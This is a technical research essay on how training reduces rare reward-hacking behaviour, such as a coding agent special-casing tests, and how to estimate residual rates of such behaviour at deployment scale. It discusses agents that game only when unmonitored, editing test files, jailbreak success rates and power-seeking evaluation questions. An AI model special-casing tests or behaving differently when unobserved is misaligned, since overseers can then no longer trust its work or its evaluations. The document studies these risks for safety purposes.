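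Without shared weights, a penalty doesn't spread to other states. Mei and colleagues show this with a task in which every action leads back to the same state, so each state is a separate decision. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for its logits is zero, and training can converge to a policy that still takes inferior actions there but is optimal everywhere else. They leave open whether training must also cover every starting state when the states are connected in such a way that the agent ends up in the same set of states under any policy. A coding agent with separate logits for each programming language, trained only on Python, would special-case Rust tasks as often as before.

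The simplest model of shared weights describes each situation s by a list of numbers φ(s), its *features*, and gives each action its own list of weights. The logit is the sum of the features multiplied by the corresponding weights. In a deep network, the features correspond to the activations of the last hidden layer, although those also change during training. If an update in situation s changes a logit there by some amount, the same action's logit in another situation s′ changes by that amount times the *overlap*,

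φ(s′)·φ(s) / (φ(s)·φ(s)).

The following direct calculation assumes exact gradients with ηΔ = 0.1, even starting odds for both languages, and training on Python tasks that all have the same features. Under these assumptions, the logit difference for Rust tasks equals the overlap times the logit difference for Python tasks.

| Overlap of Rust with Python | Special-casing of Rust after 100,000 updates | After 1,000,000 updates |
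|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 0.8 | 0.036% | 0.006% |
| 0.4 | 1.9% | 0.75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.4 | 98.1% | 99.2% |

The probability of special-casing falls as 1/t on Python tasks, where t is the amount of training, and as 1/t raised to the power of the overlap on Rust tasks. At an overlap of 0.4, ten times as much training reduces special-casing on Rust tasks by a factor of only 2.5. If the overlap is negative, penalizing special-casing on Python tasks makes it more common on Rust tasks.

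The same calculation applies to an agent that can detect whether it is being monitored. If special-casing is penalized only in monitored situations, its decline in unmonitored ones depends entirely on how far the effect of those penalties spreads. The effect spreads less if the network's features clearly separate the two kinds of situation.

### Wanted actions that training suppresses

Two games are useful for measuring this spread because some of their actions are useless almost everywhere but essential in a few places. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with 17. They also used MiniHack Corridor-5, a navigation task with 11 actions in which the agent must get through several rooms to reach a staircase.

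In any Craftax state, only five to eight actions can have an effect. The *descend* action, for instance, works only if the agent is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. An impossible action in Craftax earns no reward and does nothing except use up a turn. By default, MiniHack deducts 0.01 from the reward for an impossible action that doesn't use up a turn.

Training used PPO with three kinds of network. It ran for a billion steps in each version of Craftax and 200 million steps in the corridor task, with four runs per condition. The agents could choose any action in one condition, while in another a mask ruled out impossible actions.

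Without the mask, training made *descend* rare even on the ladders where the agent needed it. Its probability there fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million steps, and stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million steps. In the corridor task, the probability of opening a door when next to a closed one fell from 1 in 11 to below 1 in 1,000. With the mask, both actions had probabilities of roughly 50 to 100 percent where they worked.

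The agents recovered once they had visited the ladders often enough to learn the value of *descend*. They could do so because the softmax had never reduced the action's probability to zero. By the end of training in Craftax, agents with masks scored between 4 and 13 percent higher than agents without them, depending on the network. In Craftax-Classic the final scores were almost the same, and for one network the unmasked agents did slightly better. In the corridor task, the mask mainly sped up learning. One network needed 63 percent of the training steps to reach the maximum score with the mask and 84 percent without it.

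A coding agent could lose a wanted behaviour in the same way. If training penalizes the agent for editing test files on tasks where doing so is cheating, it may also become less likely to add tests when a user asks for them.

### How fast the suppression grows

Zabounidis and colleagues also prove a bound on the suppression. Suppose an action is impossible in every state the agent has visited but works in a state it has not yet reached. If the action started with probability 1/n, where n is the number of actions, its probability in the unvisited state after T updates is at most

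exp(−K_T)/n,

where K_T is the total drop in the action's logit there. The theorem assumes fixed features, an impossible action that is always worse than some possible one, and a positive overlap between the unvisited state and a weighted average of the visited ones.

The theorem gives a bound that is exponential in K_T, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that suppression is exponential in the number of training steps. Each update's contribution to K_T has the action's current probability in the visited states as a factor, and this same factor slows the removal of any penalized action. With two actions, full overlap and ηΔ = 0.1, direct calculation gives a K_T of about 5 after 100,000 updates, and each tenfold increase in training adds about 1.15. The bound then falls roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of updates.

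With many actions the bound is much looser. Suppose one of 43 actions is best and the other 42 are equally bad. By the time the probability of each bad action has fallen from 1 in 43 to 1 in 10,000, its logit has dropped by only 0.21, because most of the change comes from the rise in the best action's logit. The bound doesn't include that rise and gives a limit of about 1 in 53. The measured drop in Craftax is therefore strong evidence that suppression spreads, but it does little to show whether the decline is exponential, a power of t or something else.

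For training with an entropy bonus, the paper also derives a minimum probability of exp(−r_max/(β(1−γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β the strength of the bonus and γ the discount factor. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the minimum is exp(−10,000), which is far too small to matter. The proof also relies on the bonus raising the action's logit in the unvisited state itself, although training gets no data from that state.

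### What an agent learns when an action is unavailable

Masking prevents the suppression, but the agent then learns nothing about when an action is possible. The table gives average scores in Craftax. Agents in the last column also learned to predict which actions were possible and used these predictions as their mask in the final test.

| Network | Trained without masks | Trained and tested with masks | Trained with masks, tested without | Trained with masks, tested with predicted masks |
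|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

An agent scores −0.9 if it loses nine health points and achieves nothing. The masks had kept impossible actions out of the softmax throughout training, so no gradient had lowered the logits of those actions.

The network's features also differ between masked and unmasked agents. In masked agents, the average features of states where an action worked correlated at about 0.8 or more with those of states where it didn't. Training the network to predict which actions were possible reduced the correlation to about 0.4. In unmasked agents, the correlation fell to about 0.3 for *descend*, and Zabounidis and colleagues regard this drop as a by-product of the suppression.

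These results suggest that two ways of stopping a coding agent from editing test files would have different effects. If developers remove the editing command during training, the agent doesn't learn to avoid it when it becomes available again. If the command is available but always fails, each attempt wastes a step, and training makes attempts rarer, as it did with impossible actions in Craftax. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained language model already favors some actions, while the game agents started with all actions about equally likely.

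### Training on deliberately bad outputs

A language model has far more possible outputs than a game has actions, so training never samples most of the bad ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes RePULSe, a method that addresses this by training a second language model to produce bad outputs. The main model gets its usual REINFORCE update from its own outputs, plus an update that lowers the probability of the second model's outputs.

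The second model learns to produce each output y with a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(−βr(y)),

where p(y) is the main model's current probability of that output, r(y) is its reward and β controls the preference for low rewards. The target therefore favours bad outputs that the main model is still relatively likely to produce. Because the second model matches the target only approximately, training reweights its samples to correct for the difference. A factor α sets the strength of the extra update.

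A direct calculation for two actions shows what the extra update can do if the second model matches its target exactly. As long as the probability of special-casing is well above exp(−βΔ), almost every sample from the second model is a special-cased program. Each extra update then widens the logit difference by about 2ηα, however rare special-casing has become in the main model, so its probability falls exponentially. Once the probability is well below exp(−βΔ), special-casing becomes rare in the second model too. The decline returns to 1/t, but as if the reward gap had grown from Δ to

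Δ + α(exp(βΔ) − 1).

For Δ = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 10, the effective gap is about 2,200 times as large. After 100,000 updates with η = 0.1, special-casing would have a probability of about 2 in 100 million instead of 5 in 100,000.

With exact gradients, a penalty 2,200 times as large would have nearly the same effect as the extra update. Zhao and colleagues show that this update amounts to changing the reward if the main model supplies the samples. But in sampled training, a penalty takes effect only when a bad output is sampled, and the second model supplies such outputs.

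One alternative was to apply ordinary REINFORCE to the second model's outputs, with their average reward as the baseline, but this soon taught the main model to produce bad outputs. Nearly all the samples were bad, so the least bad ones scored above average and training reinforced them, much as training can reinforce special-casing on a plateau when other programs are broken. Zhao and colleagues also decided against the existing *unlikelihood* loss. Its gradient for each token contains the factor p/(1−p), where p is the token's probability, so it has little effect on tokens that are already rare.

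### An exact measurement for one prompt

Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its answers to two tokens so that they could measure very small probabilities without sampling error. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They counted an answer as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words, but did not use this list in training.

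Because the answers were short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad one. The model's first softmax gives the probability that the first token is on the list. The researchers then ran the model again for each of the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens to get the probability that a listed token follows, and added up the results.

Standard REINFORCE and PPO reduced this total quickly at the start of training, then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended at a much lower level. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, as one would expect if the remaining bad answers were too rare to affect it. Every method used the same total number of samples, and because RePULSe needs samples from both models, it updated the main model only half as often.

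This run had no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain why the decline under standard training almost stopped. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.1 or 1 made almost no difference. With a coefficient of 10, RePULSe still produced fewer bad answers than REINFORCE with a lower reward for bad outputs, and the two methods had a similar average reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

The test has limits. Without the KL penalty, training reduced one penalized behaviour, but the main model ended up gaming the classifier with answers such as "member member" and "contributor contributor", which score well but are useless to a reader. The second model gave some answers ending in a vulgar word that isn't on the list, so the calculated total omits some outputs that the classifier penalizes.

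### Why the curve levels off

Zhao and colleagues plot the logarithm of the bad answers' total probability against the number of samples, but they do not fit a 1/t curve or any other formula. A 1/t decline soon looks almost flat on such a plot, because each halving takes twice as long as the one before. A slower decline, such as 1/√t, or a permanent minimum would also look nearly flat.

All the runs used Adam, which complicates the comparison with theory. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient size. In the two-action case with exact gradients, this would largely remove the slowdown, because a gradient that shrinks gradually still produces steps close to the full learning rate. The probability of special-casing would then fall exponentially until it reached numerical limits.

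With sampled outputs, the gradient against a rare action is zero most of the time and spikes occasionally, when the action is drawn. If the action has its own logit, one isolated spike moves that logit by a total of about 32 times the learning rate under the Adam settings in these experiments, whatever the size of the penalty. Each draw therefore has a roughly constant effect, as in REINFORCE, and the probability again falls as 1/t. Each batch held 500 answers, so when the total probability of a bad answer is 1 in 10,000, only about 5 percent of batches contain one.

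These calculations treat the logits as separate, but in a real network the gradients from other outputs pass through the same weights. Still, they make missing samples a more likely cause of the levelling off than weak gradients. RePULSe supplies the samples that standard training lacks, and its success fits this explanation but does not prove it, because RePULSe also applies an additional penalty.

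### Larger models and the KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues also tested two larger models on many prompts. They couldn't calculate the total probability of a bad output in these tests, so they estimated it by sampling and counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
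| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Held-out prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Samples per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Both models were trained on 20,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and requests for harmful content. Training used four passes over the prompts for the standard methods and two for RePULSe, to make up for its extra sampling. The thresholds were strict, so most outputs below them were egregiously bad, but some undesirable outputs were not counted.

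Bad outputs were rare by the end. Zhao and colleagues also compared the average return of each model's worst outputs, using the worst 0.01 percent for SmolLM and the worst 0.3 percent for Llama. They chose these shares so that the rewards would resemble those below the thresholds. If the shares are close to the actual rates of bad outputs, a single SmolLM run had about 5 bad outputs among its 50,000 samples, and a Llama run about 30 among 10,000. Averaging over several runs was therefore essential, especially for SmolLM.

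RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the standard methods between the rate of bad outputs and the *return*, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs. The researchers tried values between 0.003 and 1 for α, the strength of the extra update, and those between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values lowered the average return too much, and lower ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

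The KL penalty could also explain why bad outputs persist in these tests. At the optimum, the odds of a bad output against one that scores ten points higher equal the original odds times exp(−10/c), where c is the penalty coefficient. For Llama, with c = 2, this factor is about 0.7 percent, so bad outputs that were common at first could remain measurable however long training lasted. For SmolLM, with c = 0.2, the factor is about 2 in 10²², so the KL penalty is a weak explanation except on prompts where the original model rarely produced outputs that scored much better than the bad ones.

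Going from two passes through the prompts to four improved the standard methods' trade-off only modestly, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that training was close to convergence. If bad outputs were falling as 1/t, twice as much training should roughly halve them, but a modest change in a trade-off between two quantities doesn't show whether that happened. With weaker KL penalties, the standard methods gained much more from the extra passes. RePULSe could still beat them when all methods made two passes, but it was far behind standard methods that made four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win in these settings too if training lasts long enough, but they did not test this.

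They also attacked the trained models with a method that searches for a ten-token string that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to a prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 samples scored below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts. The criterion is also very strict, since a model that gives a bad answer once in a thousand samples would fail about 63 percent of the time.

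RePULSe may be harder to use on models that already behave well. If the main model almost never produces a bad output at the start, the second model has few examples to learn from. A developer who wants to remove a one-in-a-million form of special-casing would first need a way to find it.

### When unlikely tokens get the full penalty

Continuing to penalize rare outputs at full strength as they become rarer also speeds up their removal, but Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *DISPO* that this can ruin a model. They trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

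Their training samples answers from a frozen copy of the model, then makes several updates from those answers. By the later updates, the model being trained differs from the copy. To correct for this, training multiplies each token's update by an *importance weight*, the token's current probability divided by its probability in the frozen copy.

For tokens in wrong answers, the importance weight makes the average penalty proportional to the token's current probability, as in ordinary policy gradient, which slows the removal of penalized tokens. Suppose the frozen copy gave a token a probability of 10 percent and the current model gives it 0.1 percent. The answers still contain the token as often as before, but its importance weight is 0.01.

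In one experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, Karaman and colleagues kept the weight at 1 or above for tokens in wrong answers, so tokens that had already become less likely still got the full penalty. In the example, this would make the penalty 100 times as strong as with the usual weight. The model's answers shrank towards zero length and its accuracy collapsed.

The paper attributes the collapse to the gradient of a token's log probability, which grows as the token becomes rarer. But at least for the token's own logit, this gradient is one minus the token's probability, so it cannot exceed 1. In the example it rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, so the missing importance weight accounts for nearly all the difference in the strength of the penalty.

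The collapse is easier to understand because training penalizes every token in a wrong answer, and most of those tokens are ordinary words and symbols that correct answers also need. A penalty on special-cased programs would likewise fall mostly on ordinary code that correct programs also need. RePULSe also trains hard against rare outputs, but it concentrates on the outputs with the lowest rewards, and its main model keeps learning from its own outputs at the same time.

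Karaman and colleagues found the opposite problem with tokens that appeared in wrong answers and had become more likely. Such a token has an importance weight above 1, which strengthens the penalty. When they capped the weight at 1, the model began to repeat itself, its answers became very long and its accuracy again collapsed. A token with probability near 1 has a very small gradient, much as on a plateau, so the penalty was too weak to lower its probability without the extra weight.

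The complete method, also called DISPO, lets the importance weights for wrong answers vary almost freely but limits those for correct answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 61 percent accuracy with DISPO, 55 percent with a similar method that uses the same limits for both kinds of answer, and 50 percent with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

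DAPO avoids excessive penalties differently, with a rule inherited from PPO. It stops penalizing a token in a wrong answer once the token's probability has fallen by more than 20 percent since the last frozen copy of the model. If the probability fell by exactly 20 percent with each copy, a tenfold reduction would take about ten copies. This rule alone would allow exponential decline, so a slower decline under DAPO would need another cause, such as scarce samples.

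The DISPO experiments measured accuracy and answer length on mathematics problems. They did not involve a rare form of gaming, and wrong answers were common enough for training to sample them regularly. The results show the danger of penalizing rare tokens too strongly, but not how fast a rare behaviour disappears under safer settings.

### Telling a 1/t decline from other curves

None of these experiments shows that the probability of a penalized output in a neural network falls as 1/t. The one-prompt test comes closest because it calculates the probability exactly at many points during training. On a log-log plot of these data, a 1/t decline would appear as a straight line with a slope of −1. A penalty that reached the output only through shared weights, with an overlap of 0.4, would give a slope of −0.4. A permanent minimum would give a flat line, and an exponential decline would keep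 getting steeper.

For longer outputs, making such a plot by sampling takes a lot of compute. Estimating a probability to within about 10 percent requires around 100 bad outputs, so if 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, each point on the curve needs about a million samples.

An easier test would count the penalized outputs that appear during training. If their probability falls as 1/t and the batch size stays the same, each tenfold increase in the length of training adds about the same number of them. If the probability has reached a permanent minimum, the count grows in proportion to the length of training, and if the probability falls exponentially, the count soon almost stops growing. A developer who already runs a monitor on the programs a coding agent writes during training could plot this count from the logs, although it would include only the special-casing that the monitor catches.

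## From a small probability to millions of deployment episodes

A developer usually releases a model with fixed weights. The residual probability then stops falling and applies to every episode of use. Suppose the coding agent special-cases with probability p in each of N independent episodes. The expected number of special-cased solutions is Np, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1−p)^N,

which is close to 1 − exp(−Np) when p is small. For p = one in a million:

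| Episodes | Expected special-cased solutions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

In about 97 percent of deployments with 10 million episodes, the count would fall between 4 and 17.

An event with an expected count of one may still not happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would indeed produce at least one harmful output a day on average, as the paper states. But a footnote equates this average with the probability of a harmful output on a given day, which is 63 percent if the chance per query is exactly one in a million.

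Large chat services handle far more than 10 million messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### The ratio of use to training

With two actions, p is about 1/(2ηΔt) after t updates. If each update uses one training episode, the expected number of special-cased solutions in N deployment episodes is

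N/(2ηΔt).

With ηΔ = 0.1, the expected count is 5N/t, which depends on the ratio of deployment episodes to training episodes. An agent trained on 100,000 episodes and used for 10 million would special-case about 500 times, and so would an agent trained on 10 million and used for a billion. To keep the expected count below one, the developer would need more than five times as many training episodes as deployment episodes.

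Wu and Hilton (2024) make a similar argument without the formula in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Some systems will handle many more inputs in deployment than in training, so developers cannot rely on training to make a behaviour rare enough if a single occurrence would be unacceptable.

The factor of 5 depends on the training setup. If each update averages over 16 episodes at the same step size, the same number of updates uses 16 times as many episodes, and the factor becomes 80. The formula also overstates the count if special-casing was already very rare before training. An action that starts with a probability of one in a billion and never becomes more likely is expected to occur at most 0.01 times in 10 million episodes, however short the training.

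Training and deployment must also contain similar tasks. After 100,000 updates, the agent in the earlier example still special-cases about 6 percent of the time on tasks that make up a thousandth of training. If such tasks make up 1 percent of the 10 million deployment episodes, they produce more than 6,000 special-cased solutions, compared with about 500 from all the other tasks.

### Episodes with many decisions

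An agent may have many opportunities to game within one episode. If it has m independent opportunities and a probability q of gaming at each, the chance that an episode contains gaming is 1 − (1−q)^m, or about mq when mq is small. If q is one in a million and m is 200, about 1 episode in 5,000 contains gaming, or about 2,000 in 10 million.

Longer episodes do not always raise the per-episode rate of special-casing that remains after a given amount of training. Suppose training deducts Δ once from any episode that contains special-casing. If each of the m opportunities in an episode has its own logits, each q is about 1/(2ηΔt), and the probability per episode is about m/(2ηΔt). If all the opportunities use the same logits, every episode trains those logits m times, so q is about 1/(2ηΔmt) and the probability per episode is about 1/(2ηΔt). A network that partly shares what it learns between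 opportunities would probably fall between these cases.

The opportunities may also depend on each other. An agent that has hard-coded one expected output may be more likely to hard-code the next, which would concentrate the gaming in fewer episodes.

### What clean tests can establish

Before release, a developer can run the agent n times and look for special-casing. If the agent special-cases with probability p, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1−p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n, because −log 0.05 is about 3. Bounding the rate at one in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million clean trials. If the developer finds one special-cased solution, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching the same limit takes about 47 million trials.

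A thousand clean trials only bound the rate at 0.3 percent, which allows 30,000 special-cased solutions in 10 million episodes. To limit the expected count in deployment to one, a developer needs three times as many clean trials as deployment episodes. The bound also assumes that the monitor recognizes every case. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test closer to real use than most evaluations. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's last response and has the new model write another. Although the study covered about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also warns that a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations;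 the chance of seeing at least one is about 10 percent.

Additional samples don't correct for differences between the test and real use. OpenAI's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, but in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a much larger error for one form of reward hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2 after release. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

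To compare rates as ratios even when some counts are zero, Williams and colleagues estimate the rate of k events in n trials as (k + ½)/(n + 1). For a million trials with no events, this gives about one in 2 million, while the 95 percent upper bound is 3 in a million. The estimate is reasonable for comparing models, but it shouldn't serve as a safety limit.

### When the rate differs between prompts

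An average of one in a million can come from very uneven rates. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand makes the agent special-case once in a thousand attempts, and that it never special-cases on the others. Ten million randomly chosen episodes still produce ten special-cased solutions on average, but other things change:

- A user who retries one of the risky prompts 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting a special-cased solution. With a uniform rate, the chance would be 0.1 percent.
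- If users seek out risky prompts until these make up a tenth of all episodes, the expected count rises from 10 to 1,000.
- A test that runs 300 prompts 100,000 times each contains 30 million trials, but there is a 74 percent chance that none of the 300 prompts is a risky one. The 3/n bound does not apply to such a test because repeated trials of one prompt are not independent samples of what users ask.

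Automated retries are a particular problem for coding agents. Suppose a program keeps requesting solutions to a task until one passes the tests. If the agent solves the task honestly in 1 percent of attempts and special-cases the tests in 0.1 percent, about 9 percent of accepted solutions are special-cased. If the agent cannot solve the task honestly, every accepted solution is special-cased.

Angell and colleagues measured how retries affect refusals of harmful requests. They gave five models 313 such requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. They also generated one answer per request with greedy decoding.

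| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 samples per request it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests, even if the model being tested never misbehaved. But if false alarms were equally common for all models and requests, the result for Olmo means they could account for at most 17.9 percentage points in any row of the table.

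Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of the 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. A developer who tests one wording therefore learns little about the risk from users who phrase the same request differently.

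Uneven rates also change how quickly retries succeed across a set of prompts. On a single prompt with success probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Averaged over many prompts, however, the failure rate often falls only as k^(−b) for some constant b, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They prove that this happens when the density of prompts with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only then.

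If b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the average failure rate, because the remaining failures come increasingly from prompts where success is very unlikely. Schaeffer and colleagues found such distributions both for mathematics problems and for attempts to jailbreak models (get around their safety training). If special-casing follows the same pattern, retries would quickly expose the prompts where the agent is most likely to special-case, while some others would produce their first case only after thousands of attempts.

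### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use differences between prompts to predict risks in deployments larger than the test. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Even if no answer in a test shows the behaviour, some prompts will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest values indicate how high the probabilities might be in a larger set of prompts.

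The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls roughly linearly with that score. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On the extended line, −log p for the riskiest prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

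Suppose the fitted line gives a highest elicitation probability of one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the line gives about 0.2 percent for 10,000 prompts, 1.7 percent for 100,000 and 6.5 percent for a million. If the agent's residual probability of special-casing were nearly the same on every prompt, the highest value would hardly grow with more prompts, and most of the risk would come from the number of episodes.

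Jones and colleagues tested three kinds of forecast:

- the highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts
- the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a threshold
- the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each prompt once

Most of the experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had no safety training. To save computation, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a keyword within it.

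They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of extending the tail. The errors below are average differences in the base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast for dangerous substances | Error, tail method | Error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
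| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. But 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some very poor forecasts must have raised the average. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The tail method underestimated the highest probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model too early, so the tail method is the safer of the two.

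Another set of experiments used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The prompts were 100,000 different sets of instructions for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. The average absolute error for the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work. Neither set of experiments tested special-casing.

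The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would require millions or billions of prompts. The test and simulated deployment prompts also came from the same distribution, while real users can change what they ask after release.

Angell and colleagues later addressed the method's reliance on specific harmful answers by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the remaining 70 percent, and the predictions were close. If they divided the rewordings individually at random, this test was easier than it appears, because nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups.

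### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Importance sampling* lets a developer estimate how often the coding agent special-cases, even when it rarely does, by sampling from a modified agent that special-cases more often. The developer gives each special-cased solution a weight equal to the original agent's probability of producing it divided by the modified agent's, and counts each honest solution as zero. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original agent's rate.

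In an ideal case, the modified agent special-cases half the time and every special-cased solution has the same weight, two in a million. The estimate is then close to one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 4.5 percent from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would need about 500 million samples for the same precision.

The actual reduction in samples is much smaller because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues created unsafe versions of their models by adding a vector to the models' internal activations, and they matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could check these estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000 well. So their lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request, are untested.

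If the modified model rarely produces one form of the behaviour, most estimates will miss that form. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and explains that the few samples that do show the form get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable even though the modified model misbehaves often. For example, a modified agent might hard-code outputs constantly but almost never edit test files. A developer using this agent to estimate the rate of gaming would probably underestimate it.

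Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the second model. Their method starts many answers to one prompt and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by signs of the rare behaviour. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. If the developer later redefines the behaviour, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate.

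Wu and Hilton study a different source of chance, random inputs to a model that always outputs its most likely token. They used small transformers and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with more than 4 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

Importance sampling over inputs worked best. The other approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolates to the rare result, was less accurate but does not have to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible but estimating that output's probability is easy. Any method that has to find such an input would have similar difficulty with an agent that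 gamed only after a secret trigger.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks the rare event into stages. If there are six stages and one in ten of the samples reaching each stage passes it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million, yet no single stage is hard to measure. The method works in the model's activation space, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations.

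The best method in Parulekar and Liu's comparison depended on the relative weight given to overestimates and underestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new method usually beat the best earlier extrapolation method. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend choosing a method to suit the use. A developer worried about a catastrophe may prefer a high estimate, but in other uses frequent false alarms would waste effort.

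### Whether a small rate matters

Many researchers who study rare behaviours begin with the scale of deployment. Zhao and colleagues, for example, consider even a one-in-a-million failure a large risk when a model receives billions of queries. The risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. If an engineer needs two hours to find and fix a special-cased solution, ten of them in 10 million episodes take 20 hours to fix. Removing them through more training could easily cost more than the engineer's time, especially if it also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

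The calculation changes when one failure can do severe damage. A one-in-a-million chance that a special-cased patch causes a $1 billion loss adds an expected loss of $1,000 to every episode, which is more than many bug fixes are worth. Expected loss may also be the wrong standard for irreversible harm. Parulekar and Liu mention medical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles as areas where a single failure can be unacceptable.

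Most special-cased programs would not cause such damage directly. The code would have to control something important, and human or automated reviewers would have to miss the problem. If a case occurs once in a million episodes and reviewers independently miss one case in a hundred, an undetected case occurs once in 100 million episodes. The chance of at least one in 10 million episodes is then about 10 percent.

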